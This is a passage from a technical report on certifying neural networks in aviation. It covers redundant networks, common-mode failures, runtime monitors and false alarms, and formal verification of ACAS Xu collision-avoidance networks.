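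Frequent updates therefore limit what service experience can show. If 1,000 aircraft each fly 3,000 hours a year and the maker retrains the network every six months, no version accumulates more than 1.5 million hours. Even with no failures, those hours alone would support a failure-rate limit of only 2 × 10⁻⁶ per hour.

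## Combining networks with redundant channels and monitors

When testing cannot show that a network fails rarely enough, engineers can add a second network, or a monitor that blocks wrong outputs, so that harm requires two failures at once. Where the harm would be catastrophic, such an arrangement is required anyway, because no single failure is allowed to cause a catastrophic condition. The added protection lets the network fail more often, by an amount that depends on how often the two failures coincide.

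### How each design changes the budget

*Architecting Safer Autonomous Aviation Systems* (Fenn, Nicholson and colleagues, 2023) reviews designs that aircraft makers have long used and examines what happens when one part is a neural network. In a single-channel design, the network's output goes directly to the equipment that uses it, so the network must meet the function's whole safety objective. Fenn and colleagues consider this design acceptable only for functions with minimal safety requirements.

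With several networks, the result depends on the rule for combining them. Suppose each network misses an object in one case in 1,000 and reports a nonexistent one equally often, and that their errors are independent:

| Rule for reporting an object | Missed objects | False detections |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One network | 10⁻³ | 10⁻³ |
| Either of two networks detects it | 10⁻⁶ | 2 × 10⁻³ |
| Both of two networks detect it | 2 × 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁶ |
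| Two of three networks detect it | 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 3 × 10⁻⁶ |

The designer of a traffic detector might accept a detection from either network, since a missed aircraft is usually worse than a false alert. For landing guidance, giving no position is safer than giving a wrong one, so the software should pass on an estimate only when both networks agree. A vote among three networks reduces both kinds of error.

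Suppose landing guidance may be wrong without warning in at most one approach in 10 million (10⁻⁷). This table gives each network's maximum allowable failure rate per approach. The last column assumes that 1% of each network's failures affect all the networks at once or, in the design with a monitor, that the monitor misses 1% of the network's failures.

| Design | Independent failures | 1% shared or missed |
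| --- | --- | --- |
| Single network | 10⁻⁷ | Not applicable |
| Two networks that must agree | 3.2 × 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁵ |
| Majority of three networks | 1.8 × 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁵ |
| Network with a monitor and a fallback | Not applicable | 10⁻⁵ |

If their failures are independent, two networks can each be allowed to fail about 3,000 times as often as a network used alone. If 1% of failures are common to both, the factor drops to 100. A third network keeps guidance available when one fails, but it does not raise the allowed failure rate, because any two wrong networks can outvote the right one. A pair of networks must stop providing guidance when they disagree, as must a network whose monitor rejects its output. Something else, such as the pilot or a simpler landing system, must then take over.

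### Failures in common

Take two networks that each fail in one approach in 10,000. If the failures are independent, both networks fail in 10⁻⁴ × 10⁻⁴ = 10⁻⁸ of approaches. If a share β of each network's failures has a cause that also defeats the other, the result is approximately

P(both fail) = p² + β · p

| Share of failures in common | Both networks fail |
| --- | --- |
| None | 10⁻⁸ |
| 0.1% | 1.1 × 10⁻⁷ |
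| 1% | 10⁻⁶ |
| 10% | 10⁻⁵ |

If the two networks share 1% of their failures, the pair misses a target of 10⁻⁷ by a factor of ten. To meet the target, they can share only about one failure in 1,100. If both networks become ten times more reliable but still share 1% of their failures, joint failures fall by a factor of ten, not the factor of a hundred expected if failures were independent.

Failures can coincide even if the networks have no component in common. Suppose that two dissimilar sign detectors have the miss rates from the first section, 40% in low sun (2% of images) and 1% in other light, and that their errors are independent within each kind of light. Both then miss

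0.02 × 0.40² + 0.98 × 0.01² = 0.33%

of signs. Multiplying their overall miss rates of 1.78% gives 0.03%, which is ten times too low, because low sun is difficult for both.

If the second detector instead works well in low sun but misses 40% of signs in a different 2% of images, its overall miss rate is still 1.78%. The two detectors together, however, miss only 0.026% of signs, slightly less than independence predicts. Redundancy therefore works best when the channels have different weaknesses, which is a good reason to use different sensors.

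### How often programs and networks fail together

Programs written separately can still fail on the same inputs, although software engineers once hoped that separate teams would make unrelated mistakes. John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested this in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (1986). Students at two American universities independently wrote 27 programs from the same specification, for a simplified missile-defense problem. On a million random inputs, six programs never failed, and even the worst failed on fewer than 1%. Two or more programs failed on the same input 1,255 times, about ten times as often as would be expected if their failures were independent. On two of the inputs, eight programs failed.

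Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS*, treat dependence between channel failures as a robust and replicated finding. Diversity still makes failures one or two orders of magnitude rarer on average. Two channels that each fail with probability 10⁻⁴ would then fail together with probability 10⁻⁵ or 10⁻⁶, instead of the 10⁻⁸ expected if their failures were independent.

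Neural networks can share even more of their failures. Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021), in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help*, trained networks to recognize handwritten characters and small photographs, and varied the training data, the type of network and the starting values. Even for the most diverse networks, the correlation ρ between failures was close to 0.60. For two networks with the same failure rate p,

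P(both fail) = p² + ρ · p · (1 − p)

so for rare failures, ρ is about the same as β. If both networks are wrong on 5% of images and ρ is 0.6, the second is wrong on 62% of the images that defeat the first. Independence would predict 5%.

Gottschalk and colleagues also trained groups of up to five networks with a penalty for failing together. The penalty could reduce the average correlation to zero, but it made the individual networks worse. Giving the networks different views of three-dimensional digits, to imitate different sensors, reduced the correlation more efficiently. The groups still performed far worse than independent networks would.

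The 0.60 may not apply to runway detectors that fail once in 10,000 approaches. Standard image collections contain wrong labels, which make all good networks appear to fail together. The measure also counts two different wrong answers as a joint failure, although software that compares the answers would detect the disagreement. But the measured value is 60 times the 1% in the calculations above, so a maker cannot assume the share is small.

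If two networks did fail independently, a manufacturer could show a joint failure rate of 10⁻⁷ by testing each for a rate of 3.2 × 10⁻⁴, according to Gottschalk and colleagues' formula. This would take about 23,000 failure-free trials in total instead of 30 million.

Confirming that the two networks rarely fail together takes as many trials as testing the pair directly. Suppose the first network fails with probability 10⁻⁴ per trial. For the pair to reach 10⁻⁷, the second may fail in at most one in 1,000 of the cases where the first fails. By the zero-failure rule, the maker needs 3,000 failures of the first network, all of which the second handles correctly. Collecting them takes 30 million trials, the same number the rule requires for a direct test of the pair.

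### Independence in published designs

In *Runway Sign Classifier*, Dmitriev, Schumann and colleagues (2023) use two dissimilar networks to raise a sign detector from assurance level D to level C. They develop each network to level D and add a monitor that compares the outputs. One network processes the image in a single pass, while the other first proposes regions that may contain a sign and then classifies them. Different people built the networks in different programming languages, and each network was trained on images from a different flight simulator.

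The monitor passes on the first network's output only if both networks name the same sign and the boxes they draw around it overlap enough. It measures the overlap as the area the boxes share divided by the total area they cover. The average was 0.66, and the team set the minimum at 0.32 to keep the system available more than 95% of the time. (The paper gives a standard deviation of 0.54, which is impossible for values between 0 and 1. The distribution fitted to the data implies 0.15.)

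These precautions give reason to expect fewer shared errors, but Dmitriev and colleagues do not report how often both networks fail on the same image. They chose the overlap threshold to preserve availability and did not measure what share of wrong outputs it blocks. If both networks overlook a sign, there are no boxes to compare. Both sets of training images also follow one specification, which requires three airports, four kinds of weather and distances of 10 to 16 meters. It does not require night scenes, so both networks could be equally unprepared for them.

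A proposed landing aid called Smart Eye relies more on different sources of information. Forsberg, Forsberg and Lindén describe it in *The Importance of a System-Level Approach when Bringing in New Technologies*. It looks for a runway's lights, markings and surfaces in poor visibility and tells the pilot which ones it has found. They classify a failure as hazardous if the system loses sight of these features below 100 feet, and as catastrophic if it identifies the wrong ones. In their fault tree, which uses invented failure rates, the design without redundancy does not meet the 10⁻⁷ limit for hazardous failures.

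Forsberg and colleagues propose one network that detects surfaces and markings, mainly with an infrared camera, and another that detects lights, mainly with a low-light camera. Either can provide enough information for the decision to descend, so a loss requires both to fail. If the sensors fail independently, each at a rate of 10⁻⁴, this would reduce the rate of loss from 2 × 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻⁸. But dense fog could blind both cameras, and the system is meant for such weather. They acknowledge that they have not validated the design and that the benefit of diverse networks would be hard to measure.

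To guard against wrong identifications, the system compares each object's calculated location with an airport database. In the fault tree, a wrong object reaches the pilot only if the database is also corrupt or out of date. This check is more plausibly independent than a second network, because the database doesn't come from camera images. However, the tree omits errors that happen to match a correct database. The system calculates each object's location from the aircraft's own position, so an error in that position shifts every object. In a row of identical lights, a shifted light could match its neighbor's location in the database.

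### Measuring what a monitor misses

A monitor does not have to perform the network's task, only to recognize when the network has failed. If the network fails in one case in 1,000 and the monitor misses 1% of these failures, wrong outputs get through at a rate of

10⁻³ × 0.01 = 10⁻⁵

The monitor's 1% miss rate also needs evidence, which can come only from cases in which the network fails. By the zero-failure rule, the monitor must catch about 300 independent network failures in a row to show with 95% confidence that it misses fewer than 1%. If the network fails once per 1,000 inputs, collecting 300 failures takes about 300,000 inputs. If the monitor misses one failure and the maker's plan allowed for this, the requirement rises to about 470 failures.

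Under the zero-failure rule, it also takes 300,000 inputs to show directly that the combined system's failure rate is below 10⁻⁵. As with two networks, dividing the claim into two parts does not reduce the amount of representative data needed. A better network makes its monitor harder to test because there are fewer failures to test it on. If the network fails only once in 100,000 inputs, observing 300 failures takes 30 million inputs.

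Makers can collect failures faster in difficult conditions. For the sign detector, 750 images in low sun would contain about 300 misses. But a monitor that catches those misses may not catch misses with other causes, which make up more than half of the detector's total. As before, 12 missed images of one sign count as one failure.

Some monitors need less of this data because engineers can argue from the monitor's design that it will catch certain errors. For example, a program that rejects any position estimate that jumps by 100 meters between images will always catch such jumps if its code is correct, which conventional software assurance can support. The maker then has to find out what share of dangerous errors involve a jump. Some would not, such as a steady bias caused by a wrong runway width.

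A monitor can fail at its main task, as tests on a self-driving golf cart showed. Bloomfield and colleagues used a laser scanner to watch for obstacles in the camera's blind spot. In the laboratory, the scanner sometimes missed an obstacle there or measured its distance poorly, so the team had to move the obstacle before the scanner would trigger the brakes. The problem had not appeared in simulation.

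### The cost of false alarms

The golf cart also sometimes braked unnecessarily, because it misclassified an object at a safe distance as too close and a single brake signal triggered a complete stop. Bloomfield and colleagues proposed braking only after several consecutive signals, which would reduce false alarms but delay the response to real obstacles.

In an aircraft, a false alarm forces a switch to the fallback, which carries risks of its own. Let m be the share of network failures that the monitor misses, a the share of correct outputs it rejects, and f the probability that the fallback fails dangerously when needed. The total risk is

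p · m + [p · (1 − m) + (1 − p) · a] · f

The next table applies this to a network that fails in one approach in 1,000 and a fallback that fails in one use in 1,000. It assumes that making the monitor ten times better at catching failures also makes false alarms ten times more frequent.

| Failures missed | Correct outputs rejected | Risk from missed failures | Risk from using the fallback | Total |
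| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 0.1% | 10⁻⁴ | 1.9 × 10⁻⁶ | 1.0 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 1% | 1% | 10⁻⁵ | 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ | 2.1 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 0.1% | 10% | 10⁻⁶ | 1.0 × 10⁻⁴ | 1.0 × 10⁻⁴ |

The strictest monitor is no safer than the most lenient one. In the middle row, false alarms make up 91% of all alarms, so pilots might start to ignore them. When the fallback is included, the risk is twice what a calculation based only on missed failures would give.

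### Unfamiliar images and unstable answers

An out-of-distribution input is unlike the data used to train and test the network, so the network's measured failure rate does not apply to it. The simplest way to detect such inputs is to check whether conditions such as altitude, time of day and brightness lie within the operational design domain. A more elaborate detector flags an image if an autoencoder cannot reconstruct it accurately. Another option is to run several networks and flag images on which they disagree, though this fails if they all make the same mistake.

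Cima and colleagues ask makers to quantify the probability that an out-of-distribution input goes undetected. If such inputs occur in one approach in 1,000 and the detector misses 10% of them, the network operates without a performance guarantee in one approach in 10,000. Estimating the miss rate requires a representative sample of unfamiliar conditions, but developers can only include conditions they have thought of.

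Even a perfect detector of this kind does not catch failures on familiar images. If half of a network's failures occur on such images, the detector reduces a failure rate of 10⁻³ only to 5 × 10⁻⁴. Fenn and colleagues point out that monitors for these failures are hard to specify because nobody knows in advance which ordinary inputs will cause the network to fail.

The network's own confidence could help if it were accurate. Among outputs with 70% confidence, about 30% should be wrong, but Cima and colleagues note that modern networks often do not meet this condition without correction. *Challenges in Using Neural Networks in Safety-Critical Applications* (Forsberg, Lindén and colleagues) summarizes a comparison of several ways to estimate uncertainty, all of which did better than the network's standard confidence scores. The more cautious methods rejected more wrong answers, but also more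 correct ones.

*DEM* (Katz, Levy and colleagues, 2024) instead tests how stable each output is. The software makes 1,000 copies of an image with small random changes and counts how many the network classifies the same way as the original. If the count is too low, the software flags the output for a human to check. Developers set the threshold and the size of the changes separately for each class of object.

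The method was tested on two networks that classify small photographs into ten classes. The tests used adversarial inputs, which are images altered slightly to make a network give a wrong answer. The comparison method, Local Intrinsic Dimension, checks for unusual patterns of activity inside the network.

| Method | Adversarial inputs caught, by class | Genuine images accepted, by class |
| --- | --- | --- |
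| DEM | 86–99% | 50–99% |
| Local Intrinsic Dimension | 30–57% | 74–92% |

In tests of one network on images of frogs, DEM caught 99% of 452 adversarial inputs and accepted 99% of genuine images. Even this result shows, with 95% confidence, only that DEM misses less than about 2% of such inputs. For cats, it rejected about half of the genuine images. Katz and colleagues acknowledge that the overall results do not meet aviation standards.

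The test also excluded all images that the networks misclassified without any tampering, so it does not show whether DEM catches ordinary errors. Small random changes can often undo adversarial ones, but a sign hidden by glare will probably remain hidden in all 1,000 copies. DEM is therefore best suited to catching errors that a small change in the image would correct, and counting detections over several images already removes many of these.

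### The case for and against run-time assurance

Run-time assurance, described in ASTM International's standard F3269, relies most heavily on the monitor. It combines a complex function that engineers cannot fully assure with a safety monitor, a switch, and a simpler recovery function. Engineers develop the last three with conventional methods. When the monitor detects danger, the switch gives control to the recovery function. If these three parts always work, the complex function cannot cause harm, however often it fails.

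This would let makers use a network without first proving it reliable. The standard's example treats a human pilot as the complex function and adds a system that prevents flight into terrain. Fenn and colleagues see compelling evidence that the approach works in aviation, and cite an automatic system that keeps fighter aircraft from hitting the ground.

Cima and colleagues, writing for EASA and Daedalean, accept that the approach can be valid where it is possible, but they do not accept that it can generally replace assurance of the network. One objection is that a safe fallback may not exist. In their example, a taxiing aircraft uses a neural network to follow the centerline, and a monitor stops the aircraft if navigation instruments place it too far to one side or if a conventional vision program disagrees with the network. Stopping is simple, but an aircraft standing on an active runway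 may be in more danger than one that keeps moving.

This depends on where the aircraft is and what equipment it has. The landing system in the third section starts 2 nautical miles from the runway, where a pilot who receives a warning can still abandon the approach. An autonomous aircraft could do the same if it can navigate and climb without the camera. Makers can therefore answer the objection for particular phases of flight, but they need a separate answer for each.

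A second objection is that the monitor may have to be as complex as the network. To detect that a network has missed another aircraft, a monitor must find that aircraft itself. A monitor that could do so reliably would be a better choice for the main detector. Forsberg and colleagues found that many of the best monitors in the literature are neural networks. Their design for a camera-based approach surrounds one network with several monitors, and they conclude that a real implementation would be extremely difficult.

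Checking a network's output is sometimes easier than producing it. Software can compare a position estimate with satellite navigation and a radio altimeter without interpreting the image, and it only needs to detect errors large enough to be dangerous. A missed aircraft is much harder to check for, because there is no output to compare. Run-time assurance therefore suits landing guidance better than traffic detection.

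The third objection is that detecting a failure does not restore the lost function. A network that fails in half of all approaches would be safe with a perfect monitor, but useless. The hazard assessments largely address this by limiting announced losses, where the function fails with a warning, as well as unannounced errors. For autonomous landing guidance, wrong output without a warning is catastrophic but an announced loss is only minor, so in a large airplane a warning relaxes the limit on failure probability from 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻³. For autonomous traffic detection, an announced loss is still hazardous if there is a threat, so a warning relaxes the limit only from 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁷.

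The switch can also cause problems. Cima and colleagues warn that interactions between the parts may make the complete system harder to prove safe, and may even make it less safe. They want the network, its tracking software and its out-of-distribution detector to keep a high assurance level even with an added safety monitor, although they leave open whether future work could justify some reduction.

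Fenn and colleagues describe when current practice would allow such a reduction. The network may have level C if the monitor, switch and fallback meet level A, the monitor detects all of the network's failure conditions in all operating conditions, and no network failure can disable the monitor. Taken literally, the detection requirement would exclude a monitor that misses 1% of failures. Fenn and colleagues think isolation could prevent network failures from disabling the monitor, but they doubt whether makers can detect every failure or develop a network to level C.

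Formal guarantees for these designs tend to assume that the conventional safety layer never fails within its verified domain. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) makes this assumption to prove safety properties for an autonomous system. A maker still has to show that the aircraft stays within that domain and that the layer works there. Showing this is more realistic when a network's inputs are a few numbers instead of an image. For example, in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026) check a collision-avoidance network at every point of a grid and store the correct answer wherever the network is wrong.

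## Formal proof of a network's behavior

Testing shows how a network behaves on the inputs that engineers tried, and statistics extend the result to other inputs with some uncertainty. A formal proof covers every input in a stated region. For example, engineers might prove that the network advises a strong right turn whenever another aircraft is near and approaching from the left. Inputs in that region then contribute zero to the failure probability for this property in Pai's formula, however often they occur.

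A formal proof requires engineers to write both the input region and the property to be proved as formulas. They can do this when the inputs are a few measured quantities, such as distance and speed, which is why collision avoidance became a standard test case.

### Carrying bounds through two neurons

The networks in this section consist of neurons called rectified linear units (ReLUs). Each adds up its weighted inputs and replaces a negative sum with zero. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett, Dill and colleagues, 2017), which introduced a verification tool of the same name, contains an example with two such neurons. Let the input x be an aircraft's distance from the taxiway centerline in meters, negative on the left, and let the output be the strength of a steering correction:

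output = max(0, x) + max(0, −x)

Suppose engineers want to prove that the output never exceeds 1.5 when x lies between −1 and 1. They calculate the range of each neuron from the range of the input, then add the two ranges:

| Input | First neuron | Second neuron | Output |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| −1 to 1 | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 | 0 to 2 |
| −1 to 0 | 0 | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 |
| 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 | 0 | 0 to 1 |

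The first row does not prove the property because it allows both neurons to reach 1 at once, which would require x to be both 1 and −1. After engineers split the input range at zero, one neuron is off in each half and the output stays at or below 1. The property therefore holds for all infinitely many values of x.

A tool that uses loose bounds like those in the first row may fail to prove a true property, but it will not prove a false one. Splitting tightens the bounds but increases the number of cases to check. If a tool checks each neuron both on and off, two neurons give four cases and 300 neurons give 2³⁰⁰, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. A practical tool therefore has to settle most neurons without splitting.

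### Checking the ACAS Xu networks

ACAS Xu is a collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Once per second it chooses among five advisories: a weak or strong turn to the left or right, or "clear of conflict," meaning no turn is needed. An early version looked up the scores of these advisories in a table of more than 2 gigabytes, which raised concerns about the memory available in certified aircraft computers. Researchers replaced the table with 45 neural networks that together take up less than 3 megabytes.

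Each network has 300 neurons and five inputs: the distance and direction to the other aircraft (the intruder), its relative heading, and the speeds of both aircraft. The system chooses a network based on its previous advisory and the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation.

Reluplex searches for an input that violates a property. It treats the network as a set of equations and at first allows a neuron's output to be inconsistent with its input. It then repairs these inconsistencies one by one, and splits a neuron into its two cases only after repairing it five times. If every branch ends in a contradiction, the property holds. After splits on about a tenth of the neurons, the bounds on the remaining neurons' values often determined which case applied to each.

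| Property | Networks | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Distant, much slower intruder: the score for "clear of conflict" stays within a limit | 45 | Holds for 41, no answer for 4 |
| Similar situation: "clear of conflict" is never the worst option | 36 | Holds for 1, violated by 35 |
| Intruder straight ahead: never "clear of conflict" (two properties) | 42 each | Holds for all |
| Consistent advice in a particular region (four properties) | 1 each | Holds for all |
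| Large vertical separation: never a strong turn | 1 | No answer |
| Large vertical separation after a weak left turn: only "clear of conflict" or weak left | 1 | Violated |

The completed checks took about ten days of computing time. The researchers judged the 35 violations acceptable because the networks tend to repeat their previous advisory even when the intruder is far away, so the property was too strict in those cases. The violation in the last row was a real disagreement with the lookup table. Simulations had also found it, and the researchers planned to retrain that network.

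Reluplex calculates with rounded numbers. Its developers monitored the accumulated rounding error but did not guarantee that it cannot change a result, which they left to future work.

Later tools are faster, but according to Christensen and colleagues, a comparison of methods for collision avoidance found none that was both complete (always able to reach an answer eventually) and scalable (able to handle large problems).

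### From single advisories to whole encounters

None of the ten properties says that the aircraft will not collide. Each advisory changes the situation in which the system chooses the next one, so a series of reasonable advisories can still end badly. Julian and Kochenderfer (2019), in *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, therefore analyze the network together with the motion of the aircraft. They built two open-source systems modeled on early versions of ACAS X, one that advises climbs and descents and one that advises turns. Their reachability analysis determines every situation that can arise:

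1. Divide all situations into small cells, 653,600 for the vertical system and 74.1 million for the horizontal one.
2. For each cell, use a verification tool to find every advisory the network could give anywhere in it.
3. For each of these advisories, calculate where the aircraft could be one second later, and mark every cell that overlaps this region.
4. Repeat from the marked cells until one of them contains a near collision or the set of marked cells stops changing.

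A near collision means that the aircraft come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically.

In one example cell, the intruder flies level 200 to 210 feet above an aircraft that is climbing at 0 to 5 feet per second. The network advises a descent, and the pilot accelerates downward at 12.2 feet per second squared. One second later, the intruder is 201 to 216 feet above the aircraft, which is now descending at 7 to 12 feet per second. The analysis marks every cell that overlaps these ranges and continues from those cells.

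In both systems, the set of marked cells stopped changing and contained no near collision, which proves safety for unlimited time under the model's assumptions. The vertical networks gave the same advisory as their table in only 94.9% of situations, and the horizontal networks in 97.9%. A network can therefore disagree with its table in about one situation in twenty and still prevent every near collision in the model.

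The assumptions are strict, though. In the basic analysis of the horizontal system, the intruder flies straight and slightly slower than the aircraft it threatens, and pilots follow each advisory immediately at a fixed turn rate. Julian and Kochenderfer relaxed these assumptions one at a time:

| System | Change | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Vertical | Acceleration off by up to 5 feet per second squared | Still safe, with 101 feet of separation |
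| Vertical | Acceleration off by up to 6 feet per second squared | Not proved |
| Vertical | Pilot responds up to 3 seconds late | Near collisions, until a rule blocks repeated reversals |
| Horizontal | Turn rates slightly off | Not proved |
| Horizontal | Turn rates off by up to 0.2° per second, networks retrained to alert more often | Safe |
| Horizontal | Position errors of up to 5% of the distance | Not proved |
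| Horizontal | Both aircraft equally fast | Not proved |

The pilot delay exposed a real design problem. If the pilot was still following an old advisory, the network could reverse its advice, then reverse it again when the pilot responded. The other failed proofs are harder to interpret because the analysis counts a whole cell as reachable even if the aircraft can reach only one corner of it, so it may find near collisions that could never happen.

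In *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, Bak and Tran (2022) round positions, headings and speeds before passing them to the network. This leaves a finite number of inputs, so a computer can try them all. They then trace each possible collision back through the situations that lead to it, and replay the result on the original system without rounding.

They applied this to the same 45 networks that Reluplex had checked, over the full range of speeds. It usually took them less than a minute to find collisions that also occurred without rounding, even though they assumed perfect sensors, immediate turns and an intruder that flies straight. In one case, the aircraft was already moving out of the intruder's path and the network turned it back. The properties proved in 2017 had not ruled this out.

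Random simulation finds such cases much less reliably. Bak and Tran found an average of 17 collisions per 1.5 million random encounters at the same altitude. When the aircraft started at different altitudes, the average was 0.07, so most batches of that size would contain none. These averages are not failure rates in service, because the simulations sampled all speeds and directions equally. The backward search shows that a collision is possible, but a safety assessment would still need an estimate of how often aircraft meet in that way.

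Bak and Tran did prove the rounded system safe for aircraft flying at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second, but few unmanned aircraft reach even the lower speed, about 590 knots. With the speeds from Julian and Kochenderfer's horizontal analysis, Bak and Tran's method took 61 seconds on a server with 128 processors, or at most 2.2 processor-hours, compared with 227 processor-hours for the earlier method.

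Another approach starts from a proof, based on how the aircraft moves, that any controller is safe if it keeps its commands within limits that depend on the current situation. A car following another, for instance, may accelerate only when the distance and speed satisfy a formula. In *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic*, Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer (2024) then check that the network always obeys the limits. Because the first proof covers encounters of any length, this check only has to consider a single decision. They proved vertical collision avoidance safe in some scenarios and listed all the regions with violations in others.

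### Safety nets

The grid check in the previous section requires a complete table of correct answers. Christensen and colleagues train networks on every entry in the table, run them on every entry again, and store corrections for the entries the networks get wrong. In flight, software rounds the current situation to the nearest entry and uses the stored correction if there is one. Otherwise, it uses the network. The researchers call this combination of networks and stored corrections a safety net, and they built one for each of Julian and Kochenderfer's two systems.

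The network can be trained and tested on the same data, which would invalidate most evaluations, because here the data contain every input it will ever receive. The combined system matches the table at every entry regardless of the network's accuracy, and a less accurate network only requires more memory for corrections.

| | Horizontal | Vertical |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Table entries | 2.2 million | 36.5 million |
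| Entries the networks get right | 99.65% | 97.77% |
| Memory for the networks | 3.22 MiB | 1.44 MiB |
| Memory for the corrections | 1.54 MiB | 221.40 MiB |
| Total | 4.76 MiB | 222.83 MiB |

Both totals fit into a current flight management computer with 512 megabytes of memory. Christensen and colleagues compare them with the 4 GiB that a table for ACAS X requires, but their two systems are much smaller than ACAS X. In the horizontal system, both aircraft always fly at 200 feet per second, whereas ACAS X must handle speeds up to 600 knots.

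The networks compare less favorably with the systems' own tables. A safety net only has to return an advisory, which a plain list could do with one byte per entry. Such a list would take about 2 MiB for the horizontal system and 35 MiB for the vertical one. Both are smaller than the corresponding safety nets, so the networks save no memory over a list at the scale of the study. Christensen and colleagues estimate that more compact storage could reduce the vertical total to about 20 MiB, but the list could be compressed too. The networks may be worthwhile for the full ACAS Xu, which would have around 1.2 billion entries for each network instead of 54,000.

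The guarantee also applies only to the table's entries. Directions in the horizontal table are 9° apart, so rounding can change an intruder's direction by up to 4.5°. At a distance of 20,000 feet, that shifts its assumed position almost 1,600 feet to the side. The original system interpolates between entries instead of rounding, so its advice there can differ from the safety net's. Even at the entries, the safety net guarantees only that the advice matches the table, and aircraft following that advice could still collide. The table was designed to balance the risk of a collision against unnecessary alerts, and an exact copy repeats any bad advice it contains. Engineers would still have to analyze whole encounters. Bak and Tran's method should suit this, since a safety net also rounds its inputs.

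An earlier design gives a stronger guarantee between entries. In *Towards Certification of a Reduced Footprint ACAS-Xu System* (2021), Damour, De Grancey, Gabreau and colleagues also combined networks with part of the table, but they divided the situations into boxes and used verification tools on each one. They used a fast tool for the easy boxes and two slower tools, including Reluplex, for the rest. If no tool could show that the network's advice was consistent with the table throughout a box, the system used the table for that box.

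| | Damour and colleagues | Christensen and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What they checked | 304,000 boxes | 38.6 million single entries |
| How | Verification tools | Running the networks |
| Inputs between entries | Covered by the proof | Rounded to an entry |
| Scope | Turns only, no vertical separation, one pair of speeds | Turns at one pair of speeds; climbs and descents |

Running the networks is much simpler and works with any type of network. Engineers can also repeat it after converting the networks for the aircraft's computer. At the speed Christensen and colleagues measured on a workstation, checking all 38.6 million entries would take about half an hour.

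### Why images are harder

Engineers can define "the intruder is near and to the left" for ACAS Xu as a range of distances and angles. But they have no formula that defines "there is a runway here" in terms of pixels, so they cannot specify the set of images the proof should cover.

Formal verification tools can prove that small changes to a particular image leave a network's output unchanged. Reluplex proved this kind of property for inputs to an ACAS Xu network, and the same property can be defined for pixels. Such a proof covers slight sensor noise in one photograph, but not a photograph of the same runway an hour later, when the shadows have moved. It also assumes that the network's output for the original photograph was correct.

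Proofs also become harder as the number of inputs grows. Dividing each of five inputs into two ranges gives 32 boxes, while doing the same for a 12-megapixel image gives at least 2^12,000,000. *Conv-Reluplex* (2026) adapts Reluplex to convolutional networks, a type common in image processing. Better tools could make larger proofs feasible, but engineers would still need a formula for the images.

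In *NNLander-VeriF*, Santa Cruz and Shoukry (2022) obtain a formal proof by modeling how a camera forms an image of the runway. They model the runway as two lines, 40 meters apart and 3,000 meters long. The aircraft's position and pitch determine where these lines appear in an ideal camera, and a pixel is on if a line crosses one of its edges. They write these rules as a ReLU network with weights calculated from the geometry, and connect its output to the network that steers the aircraft. The combined network turns a position directly into a steering command, so a verification tool can work with a few numbers instead of pixels.

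The test used images of 16 by 16 pixels, with each pixel either on or off. The camera model requires 68 neurons per pixel for each line, or about 35,000 in total, compared with 256 in the steering network. For a 12-megapixel camera, the same construction would need 1.6 billion neurons.

Santa Cruz and Shoukry divided the possible views into 4,096 regions. They calculated how much the steering command could vary within a region without letting the aircraft reach a specified unsafe state, then used a verification tool to check that the network's command stayed within this limit. The network passed. Each region took 76 seconds on average, so checking them one after another would take about three and a half days. However, they calculated the limit by looking only two seconds ahead, in 20 steps of 0.1 seconds.

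Santa Cruz and Shoukry point out that the model leaves out image noise. It also leaves out glare, shadows, runway markings and other roads, the kinds of things that cause trouble in flight tests. It would not include the parallel runway that confused the Daedalean system at Vero Beach unless someone added it. The proof could therefore rule out errors in how the network responds to a clean outline of the runway, but not errors in finding that outline in a real photograph.

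### Proofs and the statistical budget

*Toward the certification of safety-related systems using ML techniques* (Gabreau, Gauffriau, De Grancey et al., 2022) places proofs within an assurance case, a structured argument that links each safety claim to its evidence, and applies this approach to the design by Damour and colleagues. The lookup table serves as the specification, so showing that the system agrees with it everywhere verifies the system against its requirements, but the table's correctness has to be established separately.

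If a proof covers only some situations, the rest may use up the entire permitted failure rate. An earlier example allowed an autonomous aircraft to miss one threat in 100,000. Suppose a collision avoidance system has the same limit per encounter, and engineers prove that it cannot fail in a certain share of encounters. By the zero-failure rule, they need these tests for the rest:

| Share of encounters covered by the proof | Permitted failure rate in the rest | Failure-free tests in the rest | Ordinary encounters that supply these tests |
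| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 10⁻⁵ | 300,000 | 300,000 |
| 90% | 10⁻⁴ | 30,000 | 300,000 |
| 99% | 10⁻³ | 3,000 | 300,000 |
| 99.9% | 10⁻² | 300 | 300,000 |

The last column does not change, because the remaining encounters become rarer as the proof covers more. A maker who waits for them to occur in ordinary traffic therefore gains nothing from the proof. The proof saves work only if testers can produce the remaining encounters on purpose and in realistic proportions, in a simulator or in staged flights. Alternatively, the system can hand these encounters to a conventional fallback, as a safety net does with its stored corrections.

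The maker must also know what share of encounters the proof doesn't cover. If it is 2% instead of 1%, a system that just meets the limit in the third row fails twice as often as the objective allows. This share includes encounters that violate the proof's assumptions. Julian and Kochenderfer's basic horizontal proof applies only to intruders that fly straight. If one intruder in 50 turns, the proof covers at most 98% of encounters, however well the network performs. Engineers can measure how often intruders turn from recordings of real traffic, without running the network.

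Errors in the property or the input model are harder to allow for because nobody knows how often they occur. The collisions that Bak and Tran found show that correct proofs of sensible properties can miss the hazard that matters. Assessors could follow Strigini and Povyakalo's method by treating the proof as a reason for high prior confidence and then testing the complete system. But over long periods, their confidence would still depend mainly on how sure they were beforehand that the property and the model are right, and a more elaborate proof about the same model would not change that.

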